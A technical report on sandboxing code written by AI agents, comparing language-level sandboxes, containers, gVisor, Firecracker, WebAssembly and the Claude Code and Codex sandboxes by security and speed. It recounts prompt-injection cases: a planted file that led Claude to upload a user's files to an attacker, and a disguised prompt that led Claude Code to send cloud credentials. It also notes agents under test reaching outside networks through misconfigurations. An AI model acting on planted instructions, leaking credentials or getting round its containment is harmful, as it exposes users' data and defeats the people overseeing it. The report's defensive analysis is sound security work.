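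Zhou and colleagues use types to control where data comes from. Their example agent compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The function that writes an entry accepts only one type of record, and only the function that fetches records from DBLP can create that type. The agent can still use any code to sort and filter the records. The order report could use the same method, with a `ProductCode` type that only the catalogue can create and a `get_price` that accepts nothing else. The compiler would then reject `get_price(customer)`, though a script could still send a message through its choice of valid codes.

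The method needs a language whose types track effects or capabilities. *LACUNA* (2026), another system for Scala, could be ported to any such language that can also recompile code while a program runs. Standard Python tracks neither effects nor capabilities in its types, so a host that wants these checks has to make its agents write in another language.

TACIT also does not prevent a script from revealing a secret through its running time, and the compiler cannot check what an external program does once a script has started it. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific, safe commands and running the whole system inside a sandbox.

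## Containment compared with containers and virtual machines

The outer sandbox that Odersky and colleagues recommend is usually a container or a virtual machine. Developers often call these stronger than a language-level sandbox, which can mean either that the boundary is harder to break or that code can do less while the boundary holds.

A sandbox can give code little access and still have a weak boundary. Under the strict guards written for the order report, a RestrictedPython script has two open files, one price function and three permitted methods, so it can do little harm inside the sandbox. But a single unguarded path through CPython's objects is enough to break the boundary.

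gVisor, which puts an extra kernel around a container, is much harder to break but allows far more. According to its *Security model* page, a program inside may do most things that a standard container permits, such as reading and writing the container's files and connecting to the network. If a developer puts a project folder in the container and leaves the network on, agent-written code can send the whole folder to a stranger without any escape.

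Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a similar case in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs its code in a virtual machine. The network filter let that code contact Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. An outsider reported that if a planted file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, Claude would use the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account, even though the virtual machine was working correctly.

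Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The company also concluded that permitting a domain is better understood as granting a capability, because the code can then use every function the domain offers.

### Containers and the shared kernel

On Linux, a container is a group of ordinary processes that container software isolates and restricts using several kernel features. Namespaces give the processes their own list of running programs, their own network interfaces and their own view of the file system. Control groups cap their memory and processor time. A seccomp filter restricts which system calls they may make and with which arguments.

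The code still makes its system calls directly to the machine's kernel. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes such code as "one system call away from host compromise". A flaw in any permitted call can be enough to compromise the host, and so can a flaw in the kernel mechanisms that restrict the code.

A tighter seccomp filter exposes less of the kernel but breaks more programs. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that this tradeoff led Amazon Web Services (AWS) to look beyond containers. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, but a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224, along with 52 variants of `ioctl`, a single call that covers many unrelated operations.

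Even a loose filter is worthwhile, because rarely used calls seem to contain a disproportionate share of bugs. Agache and colleagues cite a study that found only 3 percent of kernel bugs in frequently used code. Misconfiguration is a separate danger. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing technologies* attributes most container security incidents to it but gives no figures.

### gVisor's second kernel

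gVisor puts a program called the Sentry between the container and the machine's kernel. The Sentry behaves like a Linux kernel towards the code inside and like an ordinary program towards the machine. When a script asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it without calling the machine's kernel at all. Reading a file may require a real system call, but the Sentry makes that call itself and never passes the script's arguments straight through. A separate process, the Gofer, opens files on the Sentry's behalf.

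Linux has roughly 400 system calls, and the Sentry needs only about 68 of them, according to *a tour of the gvisor front*. An older log in *Gvisor inside* (2018) shows a filter that permitted 55. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, calls this filter gVisor's second layer of defence. An attacker who took over the Sentry would control a process that normally cannot open files or create network connections on the machine, and would need another flaw, in the machine's kernel, to get further.

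gVisor's kernel, the Sentry, shares no code with the Linux kernel. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most memory errors, while Linux is mostly written in C. A bug in one is therefore unlikely to exist in the other. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai chats, where the main concern is to protect the company's servers and isolate customers from one another.

### Firecracker's microVMs

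A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features prevent that kernel from accessing the host's memory. On Linux, a part of the host's kernel called KVM runs the virtual machine on the processor, and an ordinary program called a monitor sets it up and imitates devices such as disks.

The usual virtual machine monitor, QEMU, has over 1.4 million lines of code, emulates more than 40 devices and can need up to 270 system calls. AWS wrote Firecracker to replace it. At the time of the paper, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust and emulated a disk, a network card, a serial port and a small part of a keyboard controller. KVM added 120,000 lines.

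Firecracker gives the microVM a disk made of numbered blocks instead of access to the host's folders. The microVM's own kernel turns those blocks into files, so hostile code never reaches the host's large, complicated file system code by that route.

A wrapper called the jailer also confines the monitor. It gives each Firecracker process an almost empty directory and separate namespaces, drops its privileges, and applies a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls and 30 variants of `ioctl`. An attacker who broke out of the microVM into Firecracker would still be subject to these restrictions.

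AWS also considered sandboxes built into a language's runtime, but rejected them because its customers upload arbitrary Linux programs, which such a sandbox cannot run. This compatibility problem need not apply to an agent that writes only short Python scripts. Agache and colleagues were also concerned that running several customers' programs in one process makes Spectre attacks harder to resist.

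gVisor's developers dispute that a virtual machine is automatically safer than their design. Imitating a device can involve more complicated code than answering a system call, and many monitors run without a sandbox of their own. This is a fair criticism of some virtual machines, but Firecracker imitates few devices and confines its monitor.

### Trusted bases and interfaces side by side

Every sandbox in this table includes the processor in its trusted base. The table lists the host kernel only where guest code, or the layer around it, interacts with that kernel directly.

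| Sandbox | Trusted base | What the guest can call | What an escape reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestrictedPython | The transformer, the host's policy, CPython and every permitted library | For the order report, `get_price`, three methods and some basic built-in functions | The host's process, including its memory, and the user's files |
| Monty in a local worker | The interpreter, the code that manages workers, and the host functions | For the order report, `get_price`, a clock and random numbers | The worker process and, normally, the user's files |
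| WebAssembly in Wasmtime | The compiler, the runtime and the host functions | Three host functions for the order report, or about 45 functions for all of WASI Preview 1 | The host's process, including its memory, and the user's files |
| Container | The machine's kernel and the container software | Up to about 400 system calls, depending on the filter | The whole machine |
| gVisor | The Sentry and the Gofer, with the machine's kernel behind them | Most of Linux's system calls, which the Sentry handles with about 68 of its own | The Sentry's restricted process, and the machine only through another flaw |
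| Firecracker | KVM and Firecracker | Everything in the microVM's own kernel, and four kinds of device beyond it | Firecracker's restricted process, or the whole machine if the flaw is in KVM |

These numbers are a rough guide, because a single call such as `ioctl` or ToolPro's `CALL` can cover many operations.

A smaller interface may also be a weaker boundary if the code behind it is less well tested. Three untested host functions could be weaker than the Sentry's 68 system calls. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had written itself. Host functions such as `get_price` are also custom code. They may be new, and they run with the host's full authority.

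The sandboxes also restrict access in different places. Wasmtime gives the guest very few functions, but if the runtime fails, nothing restricts the host's process. gVisor and Firecracker give the guest nearly everything Linux offers, but allow the layer between the guest and the host only a narrow interface. Getting both restrictions requires combining the sandboxes.

A hard boundary can also block monitoring. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards. A host function gives a more useful record because it can log that a script requested the price of apples, whereas the kernel can record only that bytes passed through a pipe.

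### Is WASI stronger than process isolation?

WASI.dev claims that WASI's sandboxing is "stronger than typical OS-level process isolation" because its guarantees hold regardless of what the host process is allowed to do.

The claim is right about what code can do as long as the sandbox boundary holds, because a WASI guest can access only what it has been granted, even when the host could read the whole disk.

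A WebAssembly guest usually runs inside the host's process, so an escape through a compiler bug, such as the Critical ones in Wasmtime, gives an attacker all of the host's access. By contrast, the processor and the kernel keep a subprocess out of the host's memory without relying on a WebAssembly compiler. Sandboxes within a single process are also difficult to make robust against Spectre attacks, according to the abstract of *Hyperlight-Wasm*, a talk on Microsoft's use of WebAssembly.

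Companies that run strangers' code on shared machines have been cautious for this reason. *What is Hyperlight?* quotes a 2023 talk in which Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said that "Wasm lacks the kind of isolation that we require for running a public cloud". WASI.dev's claim is therefore true of how much a program can access, but not of how hard the boundary is to break. A host can use both kinds of containment by running the WebAssembly runtime in a subprocess that has few permissions of its own.

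### Kernels that deny by default

Even for width of access, the claim depends on the word "typical", because an operating system can also run a program with almost no access. In seccomp's original mode, a Linux process can only read and write file descriptors it already has, return from a signal handler, and exit. A host could open `orders.csv`, `report.txt` and a pipe to the price lookup, then switch this mode on, which would give the code nearly the same three grants as the WebAssembly module.

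Standard Python, however, requests memory and opens its own modules as it runs, so it needs a longer list of system calls, which later versions of seccomp accept. Landlock, which Mintlify's guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex dates to Linux 5.13, restricts which directories a program may read or change. The host can also start the program in a new network namespace, which has no outside connection unless someone adds one.

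*Shimmy WASM*, a developer's account of building both kinds of sandbox, contrasts a seccomp filter that blocks 62 dangerous calls with WebAssembly, which has no system calls to block. Someone must update the filter whenever Linux gains another dangerous call, which is a good argument against listing forbidden calls. A filter can instead list permitted calls, as Firecracker's does, so that a new call stays blocked until someone adds it to the list.

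Two differences from WebAssembly remain. The kernel both enforces the rules and carries out the permitted calls, so a flaw in how it does either can defeat the sandbox. The host also needs a helper program at the other end of the pipe to look up the prices.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents need compilers, package managers and test programs, which few people would want to rebuild for WebAssembly. Claude Code and Codex therefore confine ordinary programs with operating system features. Both use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS, and on Linux they use bubblewrap, a small tool that starts a program in new namespaces.

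Codex has changed how it sandboxes programs on Linux. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025), based on Claude Code's examination of the source, describes Codex using Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. By May 2026, according to OpenAI's notes in *linux sandbox*, Codex used bubblewrap to restrict file access and kept Landlock only as a fallback. Bubblewrap presents the whole disk as read-only, then adds writable access to the folders that the program may change.

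The defaults compare as follows:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Writing files | Working folder and a temporary folder | Working folder and temporary folders |
| Reading files | Almost the whole disk | Almost the whole disk |
| Network | Only through a proxy, with no domains permitted at first | Off |

Both tightly restrict writing and network access but allow broad read access. In either sandbox, a faulty order-report program could read a payroll file elsewhere on the disk and copy it into `report.txt`. Users can hide particular files. Anthropic's documentation warns that files with passwords and access keys are readable by default, and advises users to protect them.

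In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the transfer, because the instruction came from the user. With credentials readable by default, only the network limit can keep them from being sent out.

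If a sandboxed command could edit the shell's startup file, the next terminal the user opened would run the attacker's commands outside the sandbox. Both products therefore protect certain files even in folders where writing is allowed. Claude Code blocks changes to startup files, its own settings, and scripts that the version control program Git runs automatically. Codex makes Git's folder and its own settings folder read-only.

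Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but Claude's file and web tools, local MCP servers and several helper programs run outside it. If the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it unless the user has changed a setting. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Administrators can forbid both fallbacks.

In return, the user sees fewer requests for permission. Anthropic reports that people had been approving about 93 percent of these requests, and that the sandbox cut them by 84 percent. OpenAI's *Sandbox* likewise explains that Codex is designed to let the agent work without interruption inside limits the user has already accepted.

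OpenAI also runs Codex in containers on its own servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a set-up phase can use the network and any stored secrets to install software. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the container from the network before the agent starts work.

### Filtering the network and leaving it out

A network filter lets an agent reach the websites it needs, but it has to allow or block every request correctly. Claude Code's proxy checks the site name given in a command's request. By default it does not decrypt the traffic, and Anthropic warns that code may be able to reach sites outside the allowed list. It also warns that allowing a large site such as GitHub can give code a way to send data out. When domain filtering is turned on, Codex's proxy checks whether a site name resolves to a private address, but OpenAI describes that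 check as best effort and recommends further controls where attackers may manipulate name lookups.

In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems through network access that their testers had misconfigured or tried to filter. Giving a program no network connection removes the risk that a filter will allow the wrong traffic. But a misconfigured environment may have a connection its operators believe they left out, so they should try to connect from inside before trusting it.

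When an agent needs a service, the host can keep the connection and give the agent a function to call instead. Claude Code does something similar with passwords and tokens. A user can configure it to show sandboxed commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved sites. Much like the guest in Cloudflare's code mode, the command can log in but cannot leak the password or token, though it can still misuse whatever the login permits.

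### WebAssembly inside a microVM

Microsoft's Hyperlight Wasm combines a WebAssembly sandbox with a virtual machine. Microsoft explains that an ordinary virtual machine has to create devices and load a kernel and an operating system before it can start a program. Hyperlight skips these steps and gives the virtual machine only a block of memory and a processor.

Very few programs can run in such a bare environment. Microsoft therefore built Wasmtime into it, so that a component compiled for WASI Preview 2 can run there without being written for Hyperlight. In its announcement, which Slashdot's *Microsoft Announces 'Hyperlight Wasm'* quotes at length, Microsoft says that Hyperlight gives up compatibility to gain this speed. DevClass' *Microsoft releases experimental Hyperlight Wasm* reported at the release that the underlying project was still young and its interface still changing.

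heise's *Hyperlight meets WebAssembly* notes that an attacker would have to get through both Wasmtime and the hypervisor. An attacker who escaped from Wasmtime would be in a virtual machine with no operating system, no devices and none of the host's files, but could still call the functions that the host offers to the virtual machine.

This affects where a host should place its grants. Suppose the host offers the virtual machine both `get_price` and `change_price`, and relies on Wasmtime to withhold `change_price` from the order report. An escape from Wasmtime would give the attacker `change_price`. If the host offers the virtual machine only `get_price`, the attacker gains much less from the same escape.

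### An interpreter inside a container

Shemyakov's *Setting Up a Secure Python Sandbox for LLM Agents* describes a simpler arrangement. An agent sends Python code to a small web server, which runs it in a Jupyter kernel, the program that executes code in Jupyter notebooks. The server and kernel both run in a gVisor container with limits on memory and processor time.

The published code does not restrict imports, although Shemyakov lists restricted imports among its security features. It checks packages against a list of four approved ones only when the agent uses a separate installation command, and it passes all other code to standard Python unchecked. The container is therefore the only boundary. Shemyakov notes that a production version would need network filtering, without which the code could send data anywhere.

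Each request gets a new Jupyter kernel, but all requests share the container and its files, so a script can read what an earlier script left behind. For users who must not share data, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments in isolated machines, such as VMs.

A language-level layer can be useful inside a container even if a determined attacker could break it. Hermetic, a Python library that blocks network access and other side effects from within the interpreter, comes with a warning that it is "not a security boundary". Hermetic's *Threat Model* recommends an operating system sandbox as the security boundary, with Hermetic inside it and an interface that passes the tool only what it needs. The inner layer catches mistakes earlier and gives clearer errors than the kernel does, which helps an agent correct its code.

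Containers have also limited the damage from real flaws, as they did with the two escapes from n8n's Python sandbox in 2026.

### When two layers fail together

Two layers multiply an attacker's difficulties only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers fail is

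0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single flaw that defeats both at once. The total becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

which is eleven times as high. These figures are invented, but they show that even an unlikely shared flaw can matter more than the combination of two separate ones.

Wasmtime and a hypervisor are fairly independent because they share little code and enforce their limits by different means. So are the Sentry and the Linux kernel. Namespaces, seccomp and Landlock are much less independent. They block different routes of attack, but an attacker who controls the kernel they all depend on can ignore all three. Firecracker's jailer also cannot contain an attacker who gains control through a flaw in KVM, because KVM is part of the host kernel.

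All isolation layers on one machine share its processor. gVisor's developers say it does not stop Spectre-style attacks, and virtual machines alone do not stop them either. AWS turns off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, and avoids sharing files between microVMs. Agache and colleagues stress that no single layer can deal with all such attacks.

Running a sandbox inside a container can weaken the sandbox. Bubblewrap may fail to start in a container without special privileges. Claude Code has a setting that lets bubblewrap run there, but Anthropic warns that the setting considerably weakens the inner sandbox. OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's own sandbox if the container is meant to be the boundary. A malicious project can then take anything in the container, including the credentials that Codex uses.

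A layer is also only as strong as the program that can switch it off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead to a command running outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no such process, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent outside so that it could still respond when the virtual machine failed to start, but the code the agent writes still runs inside.

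Adding more layers of isolation does not block access that every layer allows. For example, if the order report's container is allowed to contact the supplier, the unrestricted `get_price` can still leak a customer's name.

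## The cost in speed, language features and engineering work

A container can run any Python program, but someone has to build and maintain it, and it starts more slowly than an interpreter written for agents. Monty, one such interpreter, starts almost at once but fails on scripts that use features it lacks. The better choice depends on how often an agent runs code, what the code imports, and how long the model takes to write it.

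### Pydantic's timings

The broadest comparison is *Comparison to Alternatives* by Pydantic, which makes one of the products tested. It gives two timings for each sandbox, most of them taken from a Mac in London on 3 September 2026. "New sandbox" is the time from requesting a sandbox to getting the result of `1 + 1`. "Ten commands" is the time an existing sandbox takes to run ten short pieces of code that together produce a small report on some orders.

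| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, from an open pool | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| CPython on WASI, precompiled, in Wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Hosted service (Daytona) | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

With no sandbox at all, `exec()` took about 0.1 ms and a new Python subprocess about 30 ms.

Monty's 0.8 ms leaves out the time to start a process, because a worker is already waiting in the pool. The figure rises to 5 ms when it includes creating the pool. The other sandboxes started from scratch, although a host could keep some of those ready in advance too. The Monty figure is also the median of 20 runs, while the others are mostly single measurements.

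Pydantic measured the WASI figure with the interpreter already compiled to machine code. When Wasmtime had to compile it from scratch, a new sandbox took about 340 ms, which is slower than Docker.

The ten-command column favours Monty more heavily. Monty keeps a script's variables between commands, but Pydantic ran the other sandboxes in a way that loses them. To restore the variables, the test repeated all the earlier commands each time, so ten commands became

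1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55.

Each of the ten steps also had to start a new Python interpreter, except in Pyodide. A host can avoid most of this overhead by leaving one interpreter running inside the container, as Jupyter does, or inside WebAssembly, as Willison's MicroPython package does. If the commands called tools, the host would have to keep the interpreter running anyway, because replaying a command that issues a refund would issue the refund again.

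The result for Daytona, the hosted service, is also open to dispute. Daytona advertises that it creates new sandboxes in under 90 ms, but Pydantic could not reproduce this with the default settings. When Pydantic repeated the test from cloud machines in London and Virginia, creating a sandbox took 0.5 to 1.1 seconds and running the first command took another 0.45 to 1 second.

Older descriptions of Monty give much shorter start-up times. The podcast Talk Python put the figure at about 6 microseconds, less than a hundredth of 0.8 ms. That figure dates from before Monty moved to worker subprocesses, when creating a sandbox took little more than a function call.

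### Measurements from other developers

An outside test supports the figure for Docker. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, timed a trivial command on a Linux laptop processor. Their own sandbox took about 6 ms, and Docker took 44 times as long, or roughly 260 ms.

Pydantic's comparison includes no sandbox built from kernel features such as Landlock and seccomp. Sandlock uses both to confine ordinary programs without a container image or administrator rights. It added about 5 ms to a command's startup time, and Python, its C extensions, Node.js and common build tools ran in it unmodified. It needs Linux 6.12 or later, and Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers.

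neoblog's *WASM vs seccomp*, written by a developer who needed a sandbox for grading homework, reports about 1.5 ms to set up a seccomp sandbox and about 15 ms for Python to start inside it. The total is almost the same as Pydantic's 16 ms for CPython on WASI, which is also mostly Python starting. The gap in startup time between Monty and WASI therefore comes mainly from the size of standard Python, and the WebAssembly boundary adds little.

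None of these tests included Monty, so Pydantic is still the only source for its 0.8 ms figure. Pydantic names the script that produced its figures, which should make them easy to check.

### What start-up time means for an agent

The differences look large when multiplied. The middle column below shows how long a host would take to start a million new sandboxes one after another. The last column assumes that an agent starts one sandbox per turn and that the model takes five seconds to write the code.

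| Sandbox | One million starts | Share of a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Monty | 13 minutes | 0.02% |
| CPython on WASI | 4.4 hours | 0.3% |
| Docker | 54 hours | 4% |
| Hosted service | 17 days | 23% |
| Pyodide in Deno | 31 days | 35% |

A user waiting for one agent would hardly notice Docker's 4 percent. They would notice the start-up time of the hosted service or Pyodide if every turn needed a new sandbox, but an agent can usually keep one for a whole conversation. Start-up time matters more when there is no model call between runs, such as when a shop saves a model-written script and runs it in a fresh sandbox for every order.

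A missing language feature can easily cost more time than a fast start saves. Monty starts about 194 ms sooner than Docker, while a script that fails because Monty lacks a feature costs another five-second model call. The two are equal when the share of scripts that fail for this reason is

0.194 / 5 ≈ 3.9%.

If more than about one script in 26 needs a second attempt, the agent would have finished sooner with Docker.

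### Loading packages

For data analysis, loading packages often takes longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in gVisor containers. Importing pandas, PyTorch or NLTK from a large shared image took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, even when the package's code was already compiled to bytecode. When the machine first had to download a custom image with all three, the sandbox took 17.4 seconds to be ready.

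A host can't always prepare the right packages in advance, because an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that the agent imported new packages after its first turn in 30.8 percent of them.

Their system, Readie, keeps a small collection of snapshots, each a copy of a container's memory with certain packages already loaded. For each script it picks the snapshot with the lowest expected time:

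*T* = *t*_base + α × *S* + *t*_missing.

Here *t*_base is the fixed time to create a sandbox (0.32 seconds in their tests), *S* is the snapshot's size in megabytes, α is the time to restore one megabyte (0.0031 seconds), and *t*_missing is the time to import whatever the snapshot lacks. Suppose a script needs pandas and XGBoost, and the host has a 32 MB snapshot that contains pandas. If importing XGBoost takes 0.7 seconds, the script can start after

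0.32 + 0.0031 × 32 + 0.7 ≈ 1.1 seconds.

A bigger snapshot would avoid the import but would slow down every script that doesn't need XGBoost.

With 33 snapshots, Readie had a script's packages ready in 0.77 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the shared image and 17 seconds when the host installed packages on demand. Its average rose to 1.9 seconds on scripts from a different source, which were less like its training data. Readie's developers ran these tests themselves. They also replayed recorded agent runs from three data analysis benchmarks, where start-up and imports had taken 1.23 of 4.40 hours in the benchmarks' own sandboxes. Readie reduced the total to 3.35 hours.

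### Running speed

WebAssembly also slows a program while it runs, by an amount that varies widely with the runtime and the machine. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) ran PolyBench, a set of numerical programs, on Linux. The suite took 1,162 microseconds as native code and 1,436 microseconds, or 23.6 percent longer, in WAMR, a small WebAssembly runtime.

The slowdown was far greater on microcontrollers. In *WebAssembly on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2025), sorting 100 numbers on one chip took 578 microseconds natively and 6,358 in Wasm3, or 11 times as long. Wasm3 interprets WebAssembly instructions instead of compiling them, which suits devices with little memory. On another chip, WAMR took 48 times as long as native code. On a server that compiles its modules, the slowdown should be closer to the PolyBench figure.

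Part of the remaining speed gap comes from the compiler. According to *Debugging Performance Issues in WebAssembly Runtimes via Mutation-based Inference* (2026), Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift, has about 200,000 lines of code and performs only some basic optimisations, while LLVM, which some other runtimes use, has about 20 million lines and hundreds of optimisation steps. The compiler is part of the trusted base, so Cranelift's users have much less compiler code to trust, but their programs run more slowly.

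For short Python scripts, the difference is negligible compared with Python's own start-up time. Pydantic's replayed commands took about 180 ms both in CPython on WASI and in ordinary subprocesses. Monty ranges from five times faster to five times slower than CPython, depending on the task, according to Mintlify's *python subset*, a copy of older Monty documentation.

Sandboxes that use kernel features can run programs at almost full speed. Wang and Zheng found that the database Redis handled as many requests in Sandlock as it did with no sandbox, but only 76 percent as many in Docker. Sandlock is slower when its supervisor has to check each network message. These checks added about 35 microseconds to a round trip.

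Interpreter speed wouldn't matter much for the order report. If `get_price` takes 20 ms to contact a server, a thousand lookups take 20 seconds in any interpreter.

### What each option lacks

A container or virtual machine offers the complete language and any package that runs on Linux. The other options leave out the following:

| Option | What a script cannot use |
|---|---|
| CPython on WASI | Threads, sockets, subprocesses, `ctypes`, and packages with C extensions unless someone has built them for WASI |
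| Pyodide | Sockets, and the few packages that nobody has adapted for it |
| Monty | Third-party packages, most of the standard library, sockets, subprocesses, and classes based on built-in types or exceptions |
| RestrictedPython | Names that begin with an underscore, some newer syntax, and whatever the host's policy forbids |
| Starlark | Classes, exceptions, `while` loops, recursion and Python packages |

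Support for C extensions is the most serious gap in CPython on WASI, because Python's main scientific packages depend on them. neoblog chose seccomp for the homework grader because it had to run students' numpy and scipy code. neoblog calls the obstacle "an ecosystem problem" rather than a performance problem, and expects WebAssembly to become practical for such code in two or three years.

Threads and subprocesses are easier to do without in a short script. Some products built on WASI offer substitutes. PyMode's *Limitations*, which describes a version of CPython for Cloudflare's servers, lists the project's own modules for network access and parallel work. But existing packages that use Python's standard network module must be changed to use the substitute.

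Monty's restrictions on classes affect more ordinary code. Defining a custom error type with `class PriceError(Exception)` is common in Python but fails in Monty. Pydantic's *Built-in functions* lists 37 supported functions, and using any built-in name that Monty doesn't implement raises an error. Scripts also can't use relative imports because Monty has no package system.

When a sandbox doesn't fully support Python, a clear error is much better than a wrong answer. According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, everything Monty implements should behave exactly as in CPython 3.14, and the documentation lists every known difference. Willison reported in May that unsupported features generally "fail cleanly as structured errors", which a model can read before trying again.

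### Whether models adapt to a subset

Pydantic's main evidence that models can work within Monty's limits is a benchmark from October 2026. It consists of 5,276 graded runs of five applications with eight models, using the same tools with code mode off and on. All the code mode runs used Monty. On long tasks, Pydantic reports these success rates:

| Model | Tool calls | Code mode in Monty |
|---|---|---|
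| gpt-6-luna | 14% | 58% |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 64% | 94% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 81% | 100% |
| claude-sonnet-5-5 | 83% | 100% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 92% | 100% |
| gpt-6-astra | 86% | 92% |
| muse-spark-1.3 | 94% | 97% |
| muse-wonder-1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Code mode also reduced the tokens used on these tasks, by 9 to 70 percent depending on the model.

The results suggest that most of these models can write working programs for Monty, at least when the job is mainly calling tools. They don't show how much the limited subset of Python hinders the models, because both columns would look much the same if models wasted many attempts on missing features but eventually succeeded. Measuring this would require running code mode in Monty and in full Python on the same tasks and counting the failed scripts.

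Pydantic describes the results as self-reported and has not published the software that ran the tests or the number of runs used to calculate each percentage. Every figure in the table matches a whole number out of 36, so each may come from as few as 36 runs. If so, the gain for muse-spark-1.3 is one extra success.

Experience at Pigment, a business planning company, suggests that instructions alone do not keep a model to a language subset. Pigment told its model not to write import statements, because the host added the permitted ones itself. Blondel, Busser and Loisel report in *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution* that the model tended to add imports however they worded the prompt. At first, each mistake required a new container as well as another model call, because the checks ran only after the container had started. A simple search for imports before starting the container avoided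 the need for a new container, but not the extra model call.

### The engineering work for the order report

Developers also have to build the connection between a sandbox and the rest of the application. For the order report, the work would be:

| | RestrictedPython | Monty | CPython on WASI | Container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and prices | Open both files, write the guards, pass in `get_price` | Pass in the orders as text and `get_price` as a function | Grant the directories, and supply prices as a file or build an interpreter that can call `get_price` | Mount two directories and run a price service behind a socket |
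| Packaging | One Python package, and a separate process with limits | One package of about 4.5 MB | Wasmtime and a Python build of about 54 MB | Docker and an image of about 50 MB |
| Updates | RestrictedPython, CPython and the host's own guards | Monty | Wasmtime and the Python build | The kernel, Docker and the image |
| Extra tests | No permitted object or module leads to anything else | Typical scripts run in the subset | Only the granted directories are visible | The network is off and the container holds no passwords |

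Monty needs the least code. Its host program, shown earlier, takes about a dozen lines, including limits on time and memory. The RestrictedPython version takes about 20 lines and has no such limits. Its guards also need review whenever the host permits another method or module, in addition to the maintainers' audit for each Python release.

The container needs no guards, but the developer has to write the price service, define the messages it accepts, and handle malformed messages. A shop with a short price list could copy the prices into a file instead, as it could with CPython on WASI.

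Some of the work is the same in every version, such as the catalogue check that keeps customers' names from the supplier. Each version also needs tests to confirm that an endless loop stops, that a script that fills the memory does not crash the host, and that scripts cannot access the payroll file.

The newer tools have frequent updates. Monty went from a 1.0 beta to version 1.7.0 in two months, and the run of Wasmtime advisories in autumn 2026 required hosts running untrusted code to be able to upgrade quickly. A company that already updates its servers and container images can add a new runtime to that routine.

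Renting a sandbox removes much of this work. In *Code Interpreter or Sandbox*, Wiggers (2026) describes building an agent that reviews contracts in a microVM run by Microsoft's Logic Apps service. It took an afternoon and eleven runs, four of which failed before the agent worked. Pydantic's hosted version of Monty costs $49 a month on its Pro plan, plus $0.10 per 1,000 runs after the first 50,000. A million runs in a month would cost about $144.

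### Pigment's production sandbox

A container can require a lot of work when strangers' requests shape the code it runs, as Pigment's June 2026 account shows. The company's Analyst agent writes Python to answer questions about business data. Its developers began with the open-source library llm-sandbox, which runs code in Docker or Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. They tried it in a test environment with no customer data, allowed only the numpy and pandas libraries, and used text patterns to reject suspicious code.

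The trial convinced them that the new agent would not be viable without code execution, which left a few weeks to make the sandbox ready for customers. They kept the text patterns as an early check but did not rely on them, because a permitted library such as pandas can expose other modules. Instead, they built the boundary from these measures, among others:

- Each container runs one script and then shuts down.
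- Containers run on dedicated machines, under gVisor, and cannot contact one another.
- They have no network access, passwords or permissions.
- Their main file system is read-only, and temporary files go to memory that disappears afterwards.
- Kubernetes limits their processor time and memory.

The developers ranked these measures by risk and cost, and left protection against the most complicated attacks until last.

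Making sandboxes start quickly took further work. Starting a new machine took more than 30 seconds, and downloading the container image to it took 8 to 12 seconds. Pigment therefore keeps idle placeholder containers running. When an agent needs a sandbox, Kubernetes removes a placeholder to make room and starts a replacement in the background. A sandbox now starts in one to two seconds on average, but Pigment pays for the placeholders all day.

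At one to two seconds, the sandbox is thousands of times slower than Monty, but a complete run of the Analyst takes about 25 seconds, so a faster sandbox would have saved at most 8 percent of that time.

Blondel and colleagues had the trusted program download large datasets from cloud storage and copy them into the sandbox. If the sandbox had downloaded the data itself, it would have needed network access and a key. Moving 990,000 rows took less than a second. The script in the container can only receive data and print text, and it has no host functions to misuse.

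With Monty, Pigment would not have needed most of the measures on the list, but Monty can't run pandas. Some of the Analyst's work might not need pandas. The first version handled only a few thousand rows, which covered most uses. Pigment's published example script finds the three largest populations in a table and their share of the total, which plain Python could do in a few lines. For harder analyses, a model would have to write the statistical functions itself, which would take more tokens and probably introduce more mistakes.

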